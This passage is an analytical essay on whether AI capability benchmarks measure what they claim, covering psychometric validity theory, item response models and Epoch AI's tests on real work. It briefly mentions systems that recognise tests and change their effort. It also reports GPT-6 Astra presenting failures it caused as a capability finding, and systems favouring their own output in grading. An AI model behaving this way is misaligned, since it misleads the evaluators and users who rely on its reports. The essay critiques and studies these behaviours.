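The multiple-choice test would pass any check of its internal structure. One ability accounts for all the answers, and the cancellation axioms hold. The items could also work the same way for every group of systems, so such invariance is not enough for validity, though it is necessary. The Rasch abilities of 2 for G and 0 for H are correct as measurements of exam skill. But the axioms and the model refer only to successes and failures, so evidence for the label "mathematical ability" has to come from outside the response matrix.

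Labeling a scale "mathematics" when it measures exam skill does little harm while the two skills rise together, as they may in most systems. The label starts to matter when a developer trains a system on old exams, which can raise its exam skill without improving its mathematics.

### Predictions, arguments and causes

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's classic paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), deals with attributes that have no agreed outside criterion. It proposes that such an attribute gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it with other attributes and with what people can observe. Testers derive predictions from the network and check them against the scores. For an AI mathematics scale, they might predict that systems with higher measured ability also write better proofs, that extra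 algebra training raises measured ability, and that changing the names in a word problem doesn't affect it.

Whether a scale passes depends heavily on which predictions the network includes. Foot length would pass as a measure of reading if the network predicted only that reading skill rises with age and goes with a larger vocabulary. It would fail if the network also predicted that a term of reading lessons improves reading skill. Testers of a mathematics scale therefore need predictions that would fail if the scale measured exam skill instead. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged that a failed prediction is ambiguous, because the fault can lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. The ambiguity is worse for AI systems, because there are few established laws about how the capabilities of these systems relate to each other.

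Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the conclusions and actions that people base on scores, not to the test itself. He described two main threats. A test can leave out part of the attribute, as a multiple-choice mathematics test leaves out proofs, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant, such as skill at ruling out options. Michael Kane later turned this view into a practical method, in which testers spell out the chain of inferences from a score to a decision and look for evidence for each link. Suppose a company wants to use system G to check its engineers' calculations because G scored 88%. The chain is:

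1. **Scoring.** The answer key is right, and the marking program recognizes correct answers.
2. **Generalization.** G would get about the same score on other items of the same kind.
3. **Extrapolation.** G would also do well on the engineers' calculations.
4. **Decision.** Given the cost of mistakes, a system that does this well is good enough to use.

Item response models mainly help with generalization. In the example, extrapolation fails even if the company knows G's ability precisely. The score could still support a more modest use, such as predicting how G will do on next year's version of the exam.

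Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden defended a simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, foot length is not a valid measure of reading skill, because differences in reading skill don't cause differences in foot length. They thought other writers had confused validity with how testers gather evidence and whether a test's consequences are good.

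Evidence for this kind of causal claim has to include some theory of how test-takers arrive at their answers. In the balance task, for example, children see weights at different distances along a beam and say which side will go down. Young children often consider only the weights, while older ones begin to consider distance too. Each approach should produce a particular pattern of right and wrong answers, so the pattern is evidence of how a child thinks. A child who has started to consider distance but can't yet combine it with weight may guess on an item that a younger child gets right, so the child with the higher total score isn't always the more advanced one.

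Causal evidence for an AI mathematics scale could come from experiments that are impossible with people. Researchers can copy a system, train one copy on proofs and another on exam technique, and see which gains more on the scale. They can also disable components that seem to carry out calculations and check whether scores fall. Borsboom and colleagues give the clearest account of what would make a scale's name correct, but nobody has a detailed theory of how something as broad as mathematical ability produces answers. Kane's method is more useful to the company, which only needs to know whether G can check its calculations.

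### Capabilities as dispositions

Testers can also look for causes without explaining a system's inner workings. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capabilities are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. We can measure its fragility by varying the force and finding out when it breaks. Testers should likewise vary whatever makes a task demanding and find out when the system fails.

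The result is a function instead of a single score:

$$p(v\mid\pi,\theta)$$

This is the probability of a behaviour v, such as giving a correct answer, when the task has features π and the system has properties θ. (Here θ can include many properties, not just one ability.) Voudouris and colleagues describe four steps for estimating it:

1. Define the system under test. A language model with a safety filter is a different system from the same model without one, just as a glass in a padded box is different from the glass alone.
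2. Form a hypothesis about which features of a task affect success.
3. Measure those features before testing, without using the system's results.
4. Vary the features systematically and estimate how the probability of success changes.

Ordinary benchmarking has been compared to measuring the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips eight improvised indicators into the cup, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of them react, so the tea's temperature is recorded as "62.5%". Hotter tea would usually produce a higher number, but the number also depends on which indicators happened to be available.

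A hypothetical multiplication test shows what the extra steps add. Its items differ in how many carries they require and in whether their numbers are common or rare in internet text, with equally many items of each kind.

| System | Common, few carries | Common, many carries | Rare, few carries | Rare, many carries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 95% | 65% | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| K | 95% | 95% | 65% | 65% | 80% |

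Both systems average 80%, so the Rasch model estimates the same ability for both. But J does worse when the problems involve carries, while K does worse only when the numbers are rare. J is probably calculating the products, and K is probably recalling them from its training data. If all the systems in a sample worked like K, a single scale would fit their answers perfectly, and a tester who looked only at the response matrix could easily call it a scale of arithmetic. The tester could discover the mistake by varying how common the numbers are.

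The method depends on testing the right features. A tester who varied only the number of carries would find that K's success rate stayed at 80% and might conclude that K calculates very reliably. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know which features matter for most AI capabilities, and regard identifying them as the main scientific task.

Capabilities, which depend on a task's demands, can be distinguished from propensities, which depend on incentives. A score shows capability only if the system tried to succeed, and a system that recognizes a test may make more or less effort than it would in ordinary use.

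### Do item response models skip these steps?

Voudouris and colleagues argue that most uses of item response theory in AI evaluation go straight to the last step, in which software infers an item's difficulty from how many systems failed it. Nobody has to say what makes the item difficult. Two items can have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons, and the estimates don't show how to write a new item of a given difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues call this circular because it defines difficulty as whatever systems fail on and ability as whatever predicts success.

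The criticism is fair for the Epoch Capabilities Index and most of the adaptive tests, which estimate difficulty without explaining it, but "circular" is too strong a word. Difficulties estimated from one set of systems can predict another system's answers badly, whereas a circular definition can't make a wrong prediction. These predictions are often good, so the estimates contain real information about the items, even if nobody knows which properties of the items they reflect.

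The missing steps are also compatible with item response theory, as Voudouris and colleagues accept. In research on working memory, people memorize a list while processing distracting material. Theory predicts that the task is harder when the distractors are the memorized items in a different order than when they are in the same order, and a statistical model then estimates the effect. The psychologist Gerhard Fischer had built this kind of prediction into the Rasch model by 1973. His linear logistic test model calculates difficulty from an item's features, for example:

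$$b=-5+1.5\times\text{digits}+0.5\times\text{carries}$$

With these invented weights, multiplying three-digit numbers with two carries has a difficulty of 0.5. A five-digit problem with four carries has a difficulty of 4.5, so a system with an ability of 2.5 should solve such problems 12% of the time. Testers can make this prediction before any system has attempted a five-digit problem. If the system then solves 60% of them, the theory of difficulty is wrong.

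Some AI scales already come close to this. BRIDGE and Fithian's analysis related estimated difficulty to the time people need, while ADeLe and C-test ONE set item demands or difficulty before testing. José Hernández-Orallo, who helped develop ADeLe and C-test ONE, is also a co-author of Voudouris's.

A second objection is that a system's measured ability depends on which other systems are in the analysis, although its real capability can't. This is true when analysts refit everything together, as Epoch AI does. But once they fix the item parameters, a new system's ability estimate depends only on its own answers. Those parameters were still estimated from a particular group of systems, which matters if the items work differently for the new one. If the items work the same way, calibrating on a different group would change the scale's zero and perhaps its unit but, apart from sampling error,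 not the relative sizes of the gaps between systems. The dependence therefore results from failed invariance or from how analysts update the scale, and isn't inherent in the measurement models.

Voudouris and colleagues also say that these models can't go beyond human ability, because people must be able to solve and verify the items. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Anyone with a computer can check the factors of a large number that nobody knew how to factor, and software can check a formal proof. The software still can't rank items that every system fails.

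Their own method is meant to apply more widely, including to tasks too dangerous to test. Testers would measure how success changes on harmless tasks with similar demands and extrapolate, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. But engineers have better grounds for their estimates, because people have already broken many samples of similar materials and know how behaviour under small loads relates to the breaking point. For dangerous AI capabilities, testers would have to assume how performance on harmless tasks relates to performance on dangerous ones.

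### When the theory of capability changes

*Position* makes the related argument that every evaluation assumes some theory of capability, whether or not the evaluator states it. Reporting average accuracy assumes classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Item response theory and models of separate skills make different assumptions, and some theories also account for how long a test-taker needs. Response time is not very informative for an AI system because it depends on hardware and network delays, but the amount of computation a system allocates to an item could play a similar role.

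The paper compared several theories using seven small open systems, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and eight tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and deciding whether a word belongs to a category. Accuracy and estimated ability mostly ranked the systems in the same order. But one Qwen system that was equally accurate on the sarcasm and category tasks got a higher ability estimate on the category task, which had harder items. The difficulty estimates apparently came from the same seven systems, so "harder" may mean little more than that the other six did worse.

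A larger difference appeared between two models of skills applied to the same answers. In the simpler one, only weak social reasoning could explain why systems were bad at recommending films. The other added world knowledge as a skill, which could also explain some of the poor recommendations, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. A developer who used the first model might try to improve a system's social reasoning when it mostly needed to learn more about films.

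The paper's largest numbers concern something else, the wording of the questions. *Position* adds a term for wording to the classical theory:

$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here φ is the observed score on question i, θ is the true score, s is the effect of the question's wording x, and ε is random error. If a benchmark has one wording per question, all from the same writers, the wording effects may not average out however many questions it has. To estimate these effects, the researchers asked each question in 20 different wordings. Compared with the original wording, the new ones raised or lowered a system's accuracy on a task by up to 15 percentage points. On a task about causation, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen system beat the 7-billion-parameter one with the original wording but lost to it with the new ones. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were less sensitive to wording.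 Their accuracy changed by up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions.

*Position* also reports that correctness on single questions varied by 10 to 50 points between wordings, but this is weak evidence that wording caused the variation. The systems seem to have had one attempt per wording, with randomness in their answers. If a system has a 50% chance of success whatever the wording, each answer will score either 1 or 0, which is about 50 points from its average.

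So the experiment supports the paper's thesis less strongly than readers might conclude from its headline numbers. Changing the theory changed what the scores meant and sometimes which weakness they indicated, but it mostly didn't change the ranking, and the 15-point differences came from rewording the questions. The paper's recommendation that evaluators fill in a card is still sensible. The card would state what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve, which conditions were varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory. A quick engineering check, which some developers would say is all a benchmark is, may be enough for choosing between two versions of the same system, but it doesn't justify announcing an advance in "reasoning".

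Current benchmarks often lack a clear definition of what they measure. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, examined 445 benchmarks for language models. According to a summary by Voudouris and colleagues, nearly half of the benchmarks aimed to measure something whose definition was contested or missing, more than a quarter used items chosen for convenience, and fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support comparisons. A benchmark with a vague definition can still predict useful work, but its developers can't say in advance what would count as a failure.

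*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues), a proposal led by Microsoft researchers, proposes that evaluators define a concept precisely, turn the definition into a scoring procedure, and apply the procedure to particular cases. The process comes from political science, where researchers measure concepts such as democracy. The paper extends it to the context of use and the choice of metric. To measure helpfulness, for instance, evaluators would need to specify who is being helped, in what setting, and whether the reported number is an average or a worst case. This would make evaluations easier to compare and criticize, but a precise definition doesn't prove that a score measures the concept defined.

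### Epoch's index against Epoch's own work

An outside criterion is a result that testers care about for its own sake and didn't use to build the scale. Epoch AI has collected one for its index by giving AI systems tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff judge the output by the standards they apply to human employees. Six systems attempted 11 tasks in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

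Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI systems and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the systems' capabilities, which is a validity error.

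In a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two newest systems were 17 points apart on Epoch's work, though they roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Epoch's work | OpenAI's system | Anthropic's system |
|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | Claude Fable 5.1: 65% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% |

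None of the six systems in the November round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude systems reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Hong also found that the systems preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to have people grade the work.

The gap counts against reading the index as a measure of how well a system does office work. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, a prediction from the network failed, and in Kane's terms, the extrapolation failed. The estimate of the gap is imprecise. If the gap between the two systems varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, 11 tasks would give a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it would be hard to rule out a true gap as small as 5 points or as large as 30. Comparing two systems with tied index scores is also a severe test. The index would probably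 do much better at predicting that both systems produce more usable work than GPT-4.

Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation, because systems may meet the easy criteria first. Epoch also removed the task of making basic charts once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. If testers keep removing tasks that systems have mastered, the average can stay at 65% while the systems improve. So the two Astra scores show a lack of progress only if both rounds used the same tasks and standards.

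Part of the gap may come from the mix of skills in the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index and Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Astra's overall lead came partly from mathematics, where it scored 170. If the newer versions have similar strengths, an employer whose work is more like software engineering than mathematics should expect Fable to do better than the index suggests.

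Models with similar scores in Epoch's data may also differ widely in how well they do freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which people judge whether an AI system's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. In Epoch's September data, Fable 5 was less than a point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. The comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-5.5 Pro is stronger than the version that attempted the freelance projects.

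OpenAI's models do better on other tests of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but call it bad at software engineering. GDPx's designers chose the fields where they expect the best AI systems to be most valuable, and left out others, such as government and real estate. Epoch's tasks are those of a small research organisation. Both are reasonable samples of valuable work, but they rank the systems differently, so neither can serve as the only outside criterion for general capability.
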